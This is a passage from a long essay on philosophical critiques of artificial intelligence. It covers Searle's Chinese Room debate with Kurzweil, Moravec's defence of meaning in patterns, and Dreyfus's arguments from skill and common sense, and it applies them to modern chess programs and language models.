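Kurzweil had predicted to within a year when a computer would beat the world chess champion, and he offered this success as a reason to trust his other forecasts. Searle answered with a chess version of his Chinese room. A man who doesn't know chess receives symbols that, unknown to him, represent positions on a board. He looks them up in a book to find which symbols to pass back. If the book is good enough, he wins and the people outside praise his chess, even though he doesn't understand the game.

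Deep Blue could examine 200 million positions per second. It usually looked twelve levels ahead, counting each side's move as one level, scored every final position using about 8,000 factors, and worked backwards from those scores to choose a move. Suppose it is choosing between moves A and B. After A, the opponent's two possible replies lead to scores of 3 and −9, and after B they lead to 1 and 0. The opponent will pick the reply that is worst for the machine, so A is worth −9 and B is worth 0, and the machine plays B. A clerk could do this on paper without knowing that −9 stands for a lost queen. Turing had written a chess program for a person to carry out by hand in 1948.

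The difficulty was the number of positions to search. With eight possible moves at each turn, as in Searle's example, a search twelve levels deep covers about 69 billion positions, which Deep Blue could examine in just under six minutes. With thirty moves a turn, which is more usual in the middle of a game, the same search would take over eighty years, so the program also had to skip lines of play that could not change its choice.

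Searle said that Kasparov was consciously studying the board and planning, and that nothing like this happened inside Deep Blue. He thought the real contest was between Kasparov and a team of engineers. In his view, we can learn no more about human chess from a machine that wins at it than we could learn about human football from a steel robot that nobody can tackle.

Chess is a less convincing example than Chinese. The Chinese word for hamburger refers to something outside the room, and the man cannot discover what it is. A bishop is just a piece that moves in a certain way, so a man who worked out the pattern behind his symbols would know the whole game, even if he didn't call it chess. Many people would also say that anything that makes legal moves and wins is playing chess. The example works better for Searle's narrower claim that Deep Blue was not aware of playing.

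Kurzweil protested that he had used Deep Blue to contrast the human and machine approaches to chess. People recognise subtle patterns instead of checking millions of positions, and he thought engineers could build machines that do the same. He proposed using a trained neural network instead of a hand-written scoring function to judge the positions at the end of each line of search. Later chess programs used this approach successfully. AlphaZero, which Google's DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned to judge positions by playing against itself and examined only about 60,000 positions per second. Stockfish, a leading conventional program, began using a neural network to judge positions in 2020.

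Kurzweil was right about the engineering, but the Chess Room applies to these programs too, because a man could carry out a neural network's multiplications by hand. Searle made this point in the review. He thought switching to networks changed nothing, because an ordinary computer can do any computation that a neural network can. The new programs do weaken his remark about the team of engineers, because nobody wrote AlphaZero's judgements into the program, and its designers could not have supplied them.

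### Simulation, duplication and observers

Searle accused Kurzweil of confusing the simulation of a process with its duplication. A computer can model every chemical step in the digestion of a pizza and calculate how much starch is left after an hour, but it does not break down any starch, as a stomach does. Searle thought that simulating a brain likewise does not produce consciousness.

Kurzweil predicted that machines would claim to be conscious and that people would gradually believe them. Searle replied that he could already make his computer print "I am conscious". He admitted that he couldn't prove the computer wasn't conscious, any more than he could prove that his chair wasn't. But engineers design computers to carry out the steps of an algorithm, and he saw no reason to think that they also do whatever the brain does to cause consciousness.

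Searle argued that simulating a brain no more produces consciousness than simulating digestion digests a pizza. The comparison illustrates his position but gives no independent reason to accept it, because it assumes that consciousness, like digestion, is a physical effect of a particular organ. Functionalists, who define mental states by what they do rather than what they are made of, think minds are more like calculators or chess players. A simulated calculator gives correct sums and a simulated chess player wins real games, because what they produce is information.

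Searle thought a deeper confusion lay behind this one. Mountains and molecules exist whatever anyone thinks of them, but a piece of paper is a dollar bill only because people treat it as one. He called features that depend on people in this way observer-relative, and he counted computation among them. Suppose, for example, that an electronic gate's output voltage is high only when both of its inputs are high. If engineers let a high voltage stand for 1, the gate computes AND, because it gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. If they let a low voltage stand for 1, the same gate computes OR, because it gives 1 when at least one input is 1.

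Searle denies that a program exists in a machine apart from the people who interpret it. This goes further than his Chinese Room argument, in which he accepts that a program is running but denies that it produces meaning. He took the same view of machine intelligence. He said that he is more intelligent than his dog because of what goes on in his mind, whereas a calculator is more intelligent than he is only in the sense that its owner gets better results with it.

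Searle called the distinction "fatal to Kurzweil's entire argument". It weakens the step from Kurzweil's forecasts of what machines will do to the claim that they will be conscious, but not the forecasts themselves, which Searle had already granted. Searle also caught a mistake that weakened the same step. Kurzweil had written that, according to the Church-Turing thesis, algorithms can solve every problem that a human being can solve. The actual thesis is that a very simple kind of computer can solve any problem that has an algorithmic solution. It doesn't establish that everything people do has an algorithmic solution, so Kurzweil couldn't use it to show that human and machine intelligence are equivalent.

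Searle also conceded, though Kurzweil overlooked it, that an artificial brain could in principle be made of some other material, as long as it had the brain's power to cause consciousness. He recommended building one the way engineers built the artificial heart, by first finding out how the organ works. This was close to Kurzweil's plan to copy the brain's methods, but Kurzweil thought copying its organisation would be enough, while Searle thought one would have to copy its physical powers, about which neuroscientists still knew very little.

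### Kurzweil's letter and Searle's answer

On 20 May 1999 The New York Review of Books printed a letter from Kurzweil and an answer from Searle. Kurzweil thought that the Chinese Room argument assumed its own conclusion, since Searle had written that the man in the room is "just a computer". Searle replied that he had started from the plain fact that he doesn't know Chinese and wouldn't learn it by following a program.

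Kurzweil also found a contradiction in the story. The machine is supposed to answer questions convincingly without understanding anything, but he argued that a competent questioner would soon expose a machine that didn't understand. He thought a convincing program would have to be as complex as a human brain, with billions of pages of rules, and that the man would need millions of years to follow it. Searle said he had never claimed that a man could actually do this. His point was that shuffling symbols does not amount to thought, even if it takes billions of steps.

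Searle is entitled to use an imaginary case, but Kurzweil's objection to it has some force. People readily agree that the man in the Chinese room understands nothing because they picture someone with a manual and a few boxes. They have no experience of a paper system as complex as a brain, so their first reaction to one may not be reliable.

Kurzweil's main reply was that the man in the Chinese room is only the central processing unit, one small part of the system, and that the understanding is spread across the whole pattern of the program and the notes. "I understand English, but none of my neurons do," he wrote. Searle answered that the man fails to understand because he has no way to get from the symbols to what they mean, and that the whole system has no way either. This is an incomplete answer to the systems reply because it asserts that the whole system can't get meaning from symbols,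 which is what Kurzweil disputed.

In reply to Searle's digestion analogy, Kurzweil said he meant a "functionally equivalent re-creation", not a simulation. A computer model of a stomach cannot digest a pizza, but a well-designed artificial stomach could. Devices already did some of the work of damaged parts of the nervous system in people with deafness or Parkinson's disease, and Kurzweil expected engineers to build devices that could do the same for the rest of the brain.

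Searle replied that the phrase "functionally equivalent" hides the ambiguity, because it could mean that a re-created brain produces the right behaviour or that it produces consciousness. A pocket calculator is as good as he is, or better, at producing answers to sums, but it doesn't have the conscious thoughts he has while working them out.

Searle was right about this. The artificial stomach is a good example because everyone knows what a stomach is for and can check whether the pizza has dissolved. In Searle's terms, it is a duplicate. A hearing implant passes the same test, since it sends real signals to a real nerve. There is no such test for consciousness, as Kurzweil acknowledged in the letter when he wrote that objective measurement cannot penetrate subjective experience. If so, he could not know that a person who moved into new hardware would still be conscious.

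Kurzweil's most persuasive case for such a move was gradual replacement. If surgeons can replace one part of the brain with an implant and leave the mind intact, they could presumably continue until no original tissue remained. Searle said that this abandoned the book's main thesis, because an implant is a physical device with effects on the brain, not software. That is a fair criticism of the book, but it doesn't answer the replacement argument. If each implant is a small computer that sends its neighbours exactly the signals the old tissue sent, the patient will go on talking as before. Searle then has to allow that consciousness might disappear during the process without the patient mentioning it. Many philosophers find that very hard to believe, though nobody has shown it to be impossible.

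Even a conscious copy of a person would raise questions about identity. Kurzweil recognised that the scanned person might still be alive in the old body. Searle asked what would happen if a million copies were made, and which of them would own the house and be married to the original's spouse.

Kurzweil also complained that, in Searle's view, nothing can be conscious without releasing neurotransmitters. Searle could answer by quoting his own concession that other chemistry might also produce consciousness. They agreed more on this point than either admitted, because both believed a conscious artificial brain was possible.

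### Moravec's defence of meaning in patterns

Moravec also wrote to the magazine. In *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil* (Moravec 1999), he calculated that the man would need perhaps 50,000 years of work for each second of intelligent conversation. Moravec's own estimate of 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the brain implies a much longer time, about three million years if the man carried out one instruction a second. Moravec thought the understanding would lie in the changing pattern of symbols in a mountain of paper, not in the man's head.

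He attacked premise 3 more directly than Kurzweil had. He thought Searle could not accept that real meaning exists in mere patterns, although computer scientists work with such meanings every day. Patterns in a computer's memory stand for numbers or sounds, and patterns in a robot may stand for beliefs or goals. Searle could reply that programmers assign these meanings.

Moravec therefore tried to explain how a machine might have meaning for itself. People attribute thoughts and feelings to one another, along with the ability to make such attributions. A machine with that ability could attribute beliefs and consciousness to itself, whatever outside observers thought. Moravec suggested that inner experience consists of this self-attribution, in brains and computers alike.

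But making an attribution is itself a mental act. If the machine makes attributions only under an observer's interpretation, the same is true when it attributes a mind to itself, so the explanation still needs an observer at the start. Moravec was willing to accept much of this. Searle and the philosopher Hilary Putnam had objected that, with a sufficiently ingenious interpretation, one could find a mind in the moving particles of a rock. Moravec answered that a counterintuitive result is not a refutation, and that such minds could exist without ever affecting us because the interpretation that reveals them is too complicated for anyone to use. Few people would accept minds in rocks to keep computation as the basis of mind, and other defenders of computation looked for a way to rule them out.

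### The chapters of 2002

The dispute continued in *Are We Spiritual Machines?* (2002), a collection in which several critics attacked Kurzweil and he answered each one. Searle's chapter repeated the argument of his review. Kurzweil now had space for a full reply, in which he attacked the Chinese room scenario itself.

Philosophers had long imagined crowds doing the work of a brain. In 1978 Ned Block described the people of China telephoning one another in the same pattern in which neurons fire, and asked whether the whole nation could be in pain. Kurzweil argued that Searle's Chinese room would need about a hundred trillion people to really work, which matches his estimate of the number of connections in a brain and was some 16,000 times the world's population. He thought nobody could tell by intuition what a system of that size would or wouldn't understand.

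Kurzweil also applied Searle's reasoning to the brain. Neurons pass chemicals to one another according to physical laws, and no neuron understands what the signals mean. If a computer cannot understand because its parts handle meaningless symbols, a brain cannot understand either. This is a good answer to the argument that the whole lacks understanding because every part does. Searle could still point out that each of us knows from our own case that brains produce understanding, even if nobody can explain how, and that nobody has that kind of evidence about programs. The comparison with neurons therefore rebuts one argument against computer understanding without showing that computers understand.

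Searle had given his best-known answer to the systems reply years earlier. If the man memorised the rule book and did all the work in his head, Searle argued, he could leave the room and converse in Chinese on the street. He would then be the whole system, but he still wouldn't know the Chinese word for hamburger. Several critics discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy deny that he would be the whole system. The philosopher David Cole asks what happens when someone puts personal questions to the man in Chinese, such as where he lives or what he had for breakfast. The answers are not the man's own and do not draw on his memories. If anyone understands the questions, it is someone else who shares his head, and the man's failure to understand Chinese is not evidence that this other person fails to understand it.

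Cole adds that one program might answer in both Chinese and Korean, with different memories in each language, while the Chinese-speaking character denies knowing any Korean. Two characters with incompatible traits can't both be identical with the machine that runs them. This is the virtual mind reply. Roger Penrose, the physicist whose doubts Vinge had cited, finds it implausible that a disembodied understanding could arise in this way without affecting the man's consciousness.

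Cole's argument shows that the man's ignorance does not establish premise 3, but it doesn't show that the premise is false. The thought experiment's description is the same whether a second mind exists in the man's head or there is only a set of answers.

### The argument applied to language models

Semafor's *‘Chinese room’ philosopher John Searle dies* reported in September 2025 that Searle had died at the age of 93. By then, people could use their phones to chat with programs that wrote fluent Chinese. His argument applies to such programs with little change. The rule book becomes a list of numbers, the strengths of a neural network's connections, and the man multiplies and adds without learning any Chinese. If the list has 100 billion numbers, each word takes about 200 billion steps, which would take him over 6,000 years at one step a second.

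Some writers accept Searle's Chinese Room argument and apply it to language models. Mishra (2025), in *We Are All Living in Searle's Chinese Room*, calls these models "Chinese Rooms made manifest", although he once preferred Douglas Hofstadter's optimistic view that meaning can emerge in complex systems of symbols. Philosophy Now's obituary, *John Searle 1932 2025*, also applies the argument to language models and concludes that they lack genuine understanding. Nissani (2025), in *Large Language Models Understanding*, reaches the same conclusion with his own thought experiment, in which an unavoidable ambiguity stops a model from tying its words to definite concepts.

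Others think the missing ingredient is contact with the world. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which describes the field as deeply divided, reviews two arguments of this kind. Stevan Harnad compared a system that has only symbols to a person trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islands, learns which messages tend to follow which, and begins to answer in one person's place. They think it could never learn what the messages are about, however long it listened.

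These arguments are less sweeping than Searle's. If symbols lack meaning because nothing connects them to objects, a model that learns from cameras and from its own actions might acquire some. This is the robot reply, which Searle rejected, arguing that sensors only give the computer more symbols. Bender and Koller also expected the octopus to fail when asked for help with an unfamiliar emergency, but current language models handle many such requests well. Searle's argument implies no such failure, so no improvement in performance can count against it.

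On the other side, the writer Robert Wright told Mounk, in *Robert Wright on How AI Thinks and Why It Should Worry Us*, that these machines perform the core functions of the human mind. The psychologists Gaurav Suri and Jay McClelland argue that human thought and a model's abilities both emerge from many simple units, none of which can think. According to Science and Culture Today's *Is Anyone Home in the Machine?* (2026), they also stress that, unlike a person, a model learns from words alone, mostly lacks goals of its own, and needs about a hundred thousand times as much text as a person reads in a lifetime. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) report in *Understanding Large Language Models* that models solve tasks researchers once thought required humanlike cognition, but also fail in ways that people do not.

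This evidence weakens the case of Kurzweil's other critics more than Searle's, because Searle had already granted that machines could perform this well. Evidence about what happens inside a model bears more directly on his position. He said the symbols in Deep Blue had only the meaning its programmers gave them, but nobody assigned meanings to the internal states of a language model. Training produced those states, and researchers have to discover what they do, for instance by tracing the circuits that lead to an answer. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, examines these internal representations alongside classical theories of meaning and reaches a more nuanced view than yes or no.

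The most developed reply to Searle's claim about observers is Ma and Kanai's *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026). Ma and Kanai accept that labels depend on observers, and cite Alexander Lerchner, who pointed out in 2026 that the same sequence of voltages could be read as Beethoven's Fifth or as stock prices. Lerchner concludes that computation presupposes a conscious being to do the reading and so cannot produce one. Ma and Kanai answer that a computer is more than a single sequence of voltages. It would have behaved differently if someone had changed its inputs or internal states, and those differences do not depend on labels. People can choose whether to call the gate above AND or OR, but under either label its output is high only when both inputs are high.

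*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) defends Lerchner against this general line of thought. It argues that somebody must decide which physical details to ignore before calling a brain and a chip two cases of the same computation, and that this decision again needs an observer. Ma and Kanai seem to have the stronger argument, because every science ignores some details, and a heart pumped blood before anyone classed it as a pump. But they claim only that a computation must have such a structure to be a candidate for producing consciousness, not that the structure is enough. They have answered Searle's argument that computation exists only for observers, but premise 3 of the Chinese Room is still open.

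Kurzweil predicted that people would come to accept machines as conscious, and some have begun to. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine announced that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. The public was sceptical, and Google dismissed him. *From Maps to Metabolism* quotes a more recent believer, who told an AI system, "You may not know you are conscious, but you bloody well are."

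Opponents of this belief still use Searle's distinction. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) compares a simulated mind to a simulated storm, which does not get the computer wet. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) is more cautious. It accepts that a system's reports about itself and its likeness to a brain can be evidence of consciousness, and that engineers might one day build a conscious machine. It objects to treating such evidence as proof before deciding which entity is supposed to be conscious. In a language model, that could be the hardware, the trained network, a single conversation or the character the network is playing. Searle and Kurzweil had the same difficulty with the Chinese room, because Searle asked whether the man understood Chinese and Kurzweil asked whether the whole system did.

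## Dreyfus's objections from skill and common sense

Searle granted Kurzweil that machines could perform as well as people but questioned whether they would understand anything, whereas Dreyfus doubted that they would reach that level of performance. Dreyfus's main arguments predate the singularity debate. He developed them from the 1960s onward against symbolic AI. His direct attack on the singularity came late, in *A History of First Step Fallacies*, a paper he gave at a conference in 2011 and published in 2012.

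In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, Dreyfus (2007) recalled encountering AI while teaching philosophy at MIT, where students from the AI laboratory told him that philosophers had failed to understand intelligence in 2,000 years and that the laboratory was now succeeding. His brother Stuart worked on computers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which hired Hubert to assess Newell and Simon's work. According to Brey's *Hubert Dreyfus* (2001), RAND released his report, "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", in 1965 over Newell and Simon's objections.

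Dreyfus thought that Newell and Simon had unknowingly adopted an old philosophical tradition. Thomas Hobbes had described reasoning as calculation, and Leibniz had hoped to settle disputes by giving every concept a number and calculating the answer. Dreyfus sided with the tradition's twentieth-century critics Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who held that people deal skilfully with things before they have any theory of them. If they were right, AI researchers would fail as the philosophers had.

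### Four assumptions behind symbolic AI

Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, argued that researchers stayed optimistic after disappointing results because they took four things for granted:

- The biological assumption is that the brain works like a digital computer, with neurons as its on-off switches.
- The psychological assumption is that the mind works by applying formal rules to symbols, whether or not the person notices.
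- The epistemological assumption is that formal rules can express everything people know, without reference to context.
- The ontological assumption is that the world people know consists of separate facts, each independent of the others.

The psychological and epistemological assumptions are easy to confuse. No cyclist balances by solving equations, but a physicist can write equations for balancing a bicycle, and a robot could use them. As Brey explains, symbolic AI could therefore succeed even if the psychological assumption were false, as long as the epistemological one were true. Both assumptions often rest on the ontological assumption, because context-free rules need context-free facts to work on.

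Dreyfus attacked the ontological assumption with Heidegger's example of a hammer. A programmer can record that a hammer is for hammering, but this leaves out how hammers relate to nails, why people build things, and the skill of using a hammer. The hammer's recorded function is only one more fact, and the program still needs a way to determine when that fact is relevant.

Dreyfus thought that engineers could in principle build an artificial agent with a body from components sufficiently like human ones, according to a quotation in the preface to his 1972 book by the Harvard computer scientist Anthony Oettinger. Dreyfus did not think intelligence requires anything supernatural, and doubted only that a digital computer could achieve it. Oettinger was surprised that Dreyfus saw the computer's main handicap as its lack of a body rather than its lack of a mind.

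Kurzweil's plan to copy the brain requires weaker assumptions than these four. A simulation of neurons could work even if people follow no rules and nobody can write down common sense, as long as a computer can calculate what each neuron does. The case against symbolic AI therefore mostly doesn't apply to that plan, and Dreyfus needed other arguments against it.

### What matters in a story about a birthday party

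Marvin Minsky believed that a few million facts about everyday objects would give a computer common sense. Dreyfus replied that the hard part was knowing which facts are relevant in a given situation, not storing them.

In a very short story, Mia has bought a kite for Ben's birthday party. Her brother tells her that Ben got one from his grandmother that morning, so she goes back to the shop. A young child can say that Mia wants to exchange the kite, though the story doesn't mention an exchange.

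In 1973 Minsky proposed that programs could understand such stories with frames, structures that describe typical situations such as a child's birthday party. Dreyfus and Dreyfus explain in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988) that the top of a frame holds what is always true of the situation, and the slots below it hold details, each with a default value. A party frame might include the rule that every guest brings a present, with a toy as the default unless the story mentions a different present.

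This frame does not explain Mia's trip to the shop. A programmer could add a rule that a present should not duplicate something the child already has. But the rule fails if Mia has bought marbles, because most children are glad to have more, or if Ben has lost his kite by the afternoon. Each exception needs another rule about when it applies.

Dreyfus's main objection was that the program has to recognise the situation before it can pick the right frame. Mia's story could belong to a frame for parties, for shopping, or for brothers who tease their sisters. If the program uses a second frame to recognise the situation, it needs a third to pick the second, and so on without end. A related difficulty, the frame problem, arises whenever something changes, because the program must work out which of its stored facts still hold. When Mia hands over the kite, its owner changes but its colour does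 not.

The endless series shows that frames alone are not enough to understand stories, but it does not prove that computers can't understand them. People recognise birthday parties, so their brains must stop the series somewhere, and a machine might also stop it with some kind of recognition that isn't a frame.

Dreyfus thought people avoid the problem through background know-how, a practical familiarity with the world that lets them see what matters without consulting rules. The Dreyfus brothers gave the example of a child who plays with liquids and solids every day for several years. The child learns to handle typical cases but may never acquire a theory of how matter behaves. Researchers who tried to write down this everyday physics produced rules that required further common sense to interpret, or formulas too complex to be in any child's mind.

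Early programs avoided the difficulty because their designers chose in advance what could matter. Around 1970 Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU obeyed English commands to move simulated blocks in a "microworld" that contained little else. Researchers hoped to combine such worlds into a realistic one. The Dreyfus brothers objected that activities such as business or theatre make sense only in light of shared human concerns, so combining microworlds that lack those concerns will never produce them. Winograd lost faith in the approach and later taught Heidegger to computer science students at Stanford.

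In his 1972 chapter *The Role of the Body in Intelligent Behavior*, Dreyfus pointed out that computers had done best at abstract reasoning, which people used to consider uniquely human, and worst at abilities that people share with animals, such as recognising patterns. He suspected that abstract reasoning depends on these shared abilities, in which case researchers had tackled the two in the wrong order.

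### How people become experts

A critic could still suppose that know-how consists of rules that people follow but cannot state. In *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), Dreyfus admitted that he had no argument against this until his brother supplied one. The brothers published it in *Mind over Machine* (1986) as an account of five stages of skill.

| Stage | How the learner decides | Example from chess |
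|---|---|---|
| Novice | Applies strict rules to features that mean the same in every situation | Adds up the value of the pieces |
| Advanced beginner | Also notices features that depend on the situation | Sees a weakness on the king's side |
| Competent performer | Sets a goal and looks for what bears on it | Plans an attack on the king and looks for pieces that can join it |
| Proficient performer | Sees at once what matters, then works out what to do | Sees within seconds that White must attack on the king's side |
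| Expert | Sees immediately what to do | The right move comes to mind |

Symbolic AI researchers expected experts to have more rules than beginners, or better ones. The Dreyfus brothers argued that people rely on rules most as beginners and gradually stop using them as they gain experience. If so, engineers who interview specialists to build an expert system collect the rules that specialists remember from their training, and the system will not match the specialists' judgement.

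Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, argued that adults who tie their shoelaces without thinking still follow the rule they learned as children, only unconsciously. Dreyfus answered that one might as well say that cyclists who learned with training wheels now use invisible ones. This is a fair answer to Feigenbaum, who had assumed that the old rule remained in use, but it leaves open whether experts unconsciously follow other rules that nobody taught them.

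The brothers also ran an experiment in which they asked the chess master Julio Kaplan to add numbers he heard at about one per second while playing a slightly weaker master at five seconds a move. Kaplan more than held his own. The result suggests that a master can play well without conscious calculation, though it comes from a single player and does not show what his brain was doing unconsciously.

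### Papert's reply and the chess record

Seymour Papert, Minsky's colleague at MIT, had anticipated this weakness before the brothers published their model. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) argued that how thinking feels tells us little about how brains work and even less about how machines must work. A person looking at a clear blue sky sees no trace of the separate cells in the retina. A program that applies rules might beat grandmasters even if they never apply rules themselves.

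Papert replied angrily and accused Dreyfus of getting most of his facts wrong. His best objection was that Dreyfus took the failure of one method as proof that no method could work. Dreyfus had written, for instance, as though a computer could find an item in a long list only by checking the entries one by one. In a sorted list of a million entries, that takes about 500,000 checks on average. A program that looks at the middle entry, discards the wrong half and repeats needs only about twenty.

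He also complained that Dreyfus ignored the size of computers. A task too hard for the machines of the 1960s might be possible for one with a thousand or a million times their capacity. Kurzweil later based his forecast on increases of that kind. Better search methods and larger machines address the worry that a computer would take too long to look through its facts. They don't solve the harder problem Dreyfus raised, which is how a program could determine what makes a fact relevant to Mia's trip.

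Papert thought that what Dreyfus saw as stagnation was a field maturing. He compared AI to aviation, where the first builders made and flew whole aeroplanes, but engineers in the 1960s worked on narrow problems of supersonic flight that an outsider would hardly recognise as progress. Papert also mocked Dreyfus for arguing on philosophical grounds that a computer could not move a mechanical arm fast enough to play table tennis. He thought this was an ordinary engineering question, and he was right. In 2024 Google DeepMind reported a robot arm that played table tennis at the level of a good amateur.

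Chess was the most public test. According to *Dreyfus on the "Fringe"* (White, 2019), Dreyfus sorted problems into four classes in his 1965 report, based on what machines could do with them.

| Class of problem | Examples | Prospects for a machine, according to Dreyfus |
|---|---|---|
| Associations | Looking up words in a dictionary, finding a way through a maze by trial and error | Fully accessible |
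| Simple formal | Games small enough to work out completely | Fully accessible |
| Complex formal | Chess and Go | Partly accessible |
| Non-formal | Translating natural language, recognising distorted patterns | Out of reach |

Dreyfus put chess and Go in the third class because no computer can examine every line of play, so he thought a player needs a feel for the whole position to decide which moves to consider. A chess program beat him while one of his papers was in press, but he was not a strong player. Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov in 1997 is much stronger evidence against his view. Shakeri (2026), in *The Metaphysics We Train*, lists beating the chess champion among the things Dreyfus doubted computers would do, and concludes that history proved him partly wrong about the engineering.

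DeepMind's AlphaZero fits Dreyfus's views better than Deep Blue does in that it examined far fewer positions, because it had learned which moves were promising, much as he said masters do. But it fits them worse in that it learned this on a computer, with no body and no human games to study. His defenders can point out that chess has a clear definition of winning, so AlphaZero never had to work out what mattered. The fourth class is therefore the fairer test. It includes translation, which Dreyfus thought machines could not do and which neural networks now do routinely.

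In 1965 Dreyfus advised researchers to stop aiming directly at human-like machines and to pair people with computers, leaving the formal work to the computers. Vinge's proposals for intelligence amplification were similar, though he hoped they would lead to superhuman intelligence.

### Neural networks and human bodies

By 1992 Dreyfus considered the argument about symbolic AI over. In a new introduction, he described his book as a view of "a bygone period of history". He called symbolic AI a degenerating research programme, a term the philosopher Imre Lakatos used for work that begins with impressive results in a narrow area and then stalls as researchers try to extend it. He conceded that nobody had proved it impossible to produce intelligence from facts and rules, but he saw no reason to think the approach would ever succeed.

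The question of what mechanism other than symbol processing could produce intelligent behaviour had troubled Dreyfus. Newell and Simon had defended symbolic AI partly on the ground that nobody had proposed one. In 1986 Dreyfus and his brother had suggested that the brain might store something like holograms of past situations, but nobody had found any. Neural networks gave him a more plausible answer, because they need neither rules nor a store of past cases.

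Geoffrey Hinton trained a neural network on family relationships. Some of its units roughly matched features people use, such as a person's generation, but most matched nothing anyone could name. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus took this as evidence that a system can behave intelligently without containing a theory of its subject.

They were much less confident that neural networks would acquire human common sense. Their doubt, which Dreyfus repeated in 1992, was about how a network applies what it has learned to new cases. Suppose a network learns the sequence 2, 4, 8. It might continue with 16, because each number is double the last, or with 14, because the differences are then 2, 4 and 6. Most people find 16 more natural, but nothing in the three numbers makes it correct.

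The Dreyfus brothers thought neural networks might simply be getting "a deserved chance to fail". They objected that if a designer restricts a network to certain kinds of pattern, it displays the designer's intelligence and will fail in situations the designer did not foresee. A network without such limits may generalize from its examples in ways that strike people as bizarre. They argued that a network learning from its own experience would see the same similarities as people only if it shared human needs, desires and emotions, and had a humanlike body that could move as ours does and suffer injury.

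The brothers' argument about sequences is sound, but it shows only that a network needs some source of human judgements about similarity. Their conclusion about bodies does not follow, because they did not show that a human body is the only possible source.

### Why AI inspired by Heidegger failed

Some AI researchers took Dreyfus's advice. In 1986 graduate students invited him to the MIT laboratory that had once dismissed him, where he spoke on why AI researchers should study Heidegger's *Being and Time*. Twenty years later he reviewed what had come of such ideas and noted that Brooks's robots reacted only to a few fixed features of their surroundings.

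Phil Agre and David Chapman's program Pengi drew directly on Heidegger. It played a computer game in which a player and penguins kick blocks of ice at one another. It treated whichever block was in a given position as something to kick or avoid, instead of tracking each block as a separate object. Dreyfus admitted that Agre had understood one part of Heidegger better than he had. But a rule still fixed the response, the program learned nothing, and Agre and Chapman had decided beforehand what could be relevant. Dreyfus concluded that they had avoided the frame problem without solving it.

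Dreyfus thought the neuroscientist Walter Freeman had found a better model by studying rabbits. When a hungry rabbit sniffs out a carrot and eats it, the brain connections active at the time grow stronger. When it next smells something similar, activity across the whole smell region of its brain settles into a characteristic pattern, as a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl wherever it starts. Freeman argued that the pattern reflects what carrots have meant to the rabbit, such as something to eat, rather than the chemicals in the air. When the rabbit learned a new smell, the patterns for all the old ones shifted slightly.

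Dreyfus thought this explained how an animal could respond directly to significance. The rabbit's past needs have shaped what it perceives, so it does not first record neutral facts and then calculate which matter.

Freeman contrasted this with computer memory, where each item has its own address and adding one does not change the others. His contrast does not apply to a neural network, because training on a new example changes connections that earlier examples also use. But a rabbit's brain still differs from a language model because it keeps changing with experience, while the model's connections normally stay fixed after training, though it can use what it has just read. The brothers' 1988 argument also implies that even a perfect model of Freeman's rabbit would treat as significant only what matters to rabbits.

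### The first-step fallacy

In his 2012 paper, Dreyfus applies a lesson from this history to the singularity. He took the term "first-step fallacy" from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel for the mistake of treating early success as evidence that the same path leads to the final goal. Calling an achievement a first step already assumes that there is a last one. Dreyfus compared this to climbing a hill and expecting to reach the sky by continuing. His brother had made the same point with a monkey that climbs a tree and claims progress towards a flight to the moon.

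Kurzweil can reply that he had far more than a first step. In a passage quoted in Searle's review in The New York Review of Books, Kurzweil counted about thirty-two doublings of computing speed and capacity since the first computers. That is a roughly four-billionfold increase, measured over half a century, and is much better evidence than the handful of programs that had encouraged Newell and Simon.

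However, a measured trend can still stop short of its goal. *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI* uses the monkey against announcements of AI breakthroughs, and grants that climbing a tree does bring the monkey a little nearer the moon. An observer could plot the monkey's height every minute and get an accurate straight line, but still not know whether the tree was tall enough. Forecasting from a trend requires knowing that the trend will last and that it measures what the goal requires.

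By this standard, Kurzweil's argument is stronger on hardware than on software. Thirty-two doublings are a reasonable basis for expecting a thirty-third. But he wanted to conclude that machines would match human minds, and he accepted that hardware alone would not achieve this. For the software, he relied on early successes in copying the brain, such as Watts's model of hearing and the artificial lobster neurons. Dreyfus's charge is fair here, because Kurzweil treated success in favourable cases as progress towards modelling the whole brain.

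Kurzweil's conclusion could be true even if his argument commits the fallacy. The Wright brothers' first powered flight in 1903 lasted twelve seconds, and in 1919 two pilots flew nonstop across the Atlantic. A sceptic who accused the Wrights of first-step thinking in 1903 would have been wrong. Dreyfus also made a bolder claim in 2012, that there was no reason to think researchers were making any progress towards AI. He added that talk of gradual progress makes no sense if AI is impossible, but he had conceded in 1992 that nobody had proved it impossible.

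One way to judge whether an advance is a real first step toward machine intelligence is to check whether it helps overcome an obstacle the critic has identified. Dreyfus had pointed to one such obstacle since the 1960s, the problem of telling what is relevant. Progress on that problem would count against his view in a way that faster chips would not.

In the paper, Dreyfus also accused singularity enthusiasts of having religious hopes. He wrote that hard-headed materialists longed to escape death by turning their bodies into information, much as Google digitises old books. The likeness to religion, which others have studied more closely, could help explain the forecast's appeal but does not show whether it is true.

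Dreyfus, an existential philosopher, thought people should respond to death by facing their limited lives as creatures with bodies, and perhaps even enjoying them. This advice about how to live is not evidence about what engineers can do, but it fits his account of intelligence. If things matter to people because they have bodies that get hungry and can be hurt, a copy of the information in someone's brain might leave out the source of everything that person cared about. Kurzweil could answer that engineers might give the copy an artificial body with its own needs.

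### Language models and the relevance problem

Neural networks have made great progress on the obstacle Dreyfus named. Current language models can easily explain why Mia went back to the shop, although nobody wrote them a frame for birthday parties. They can do this partly because of attention, a method most of them use to calculate which words in a text are relevant to one another.

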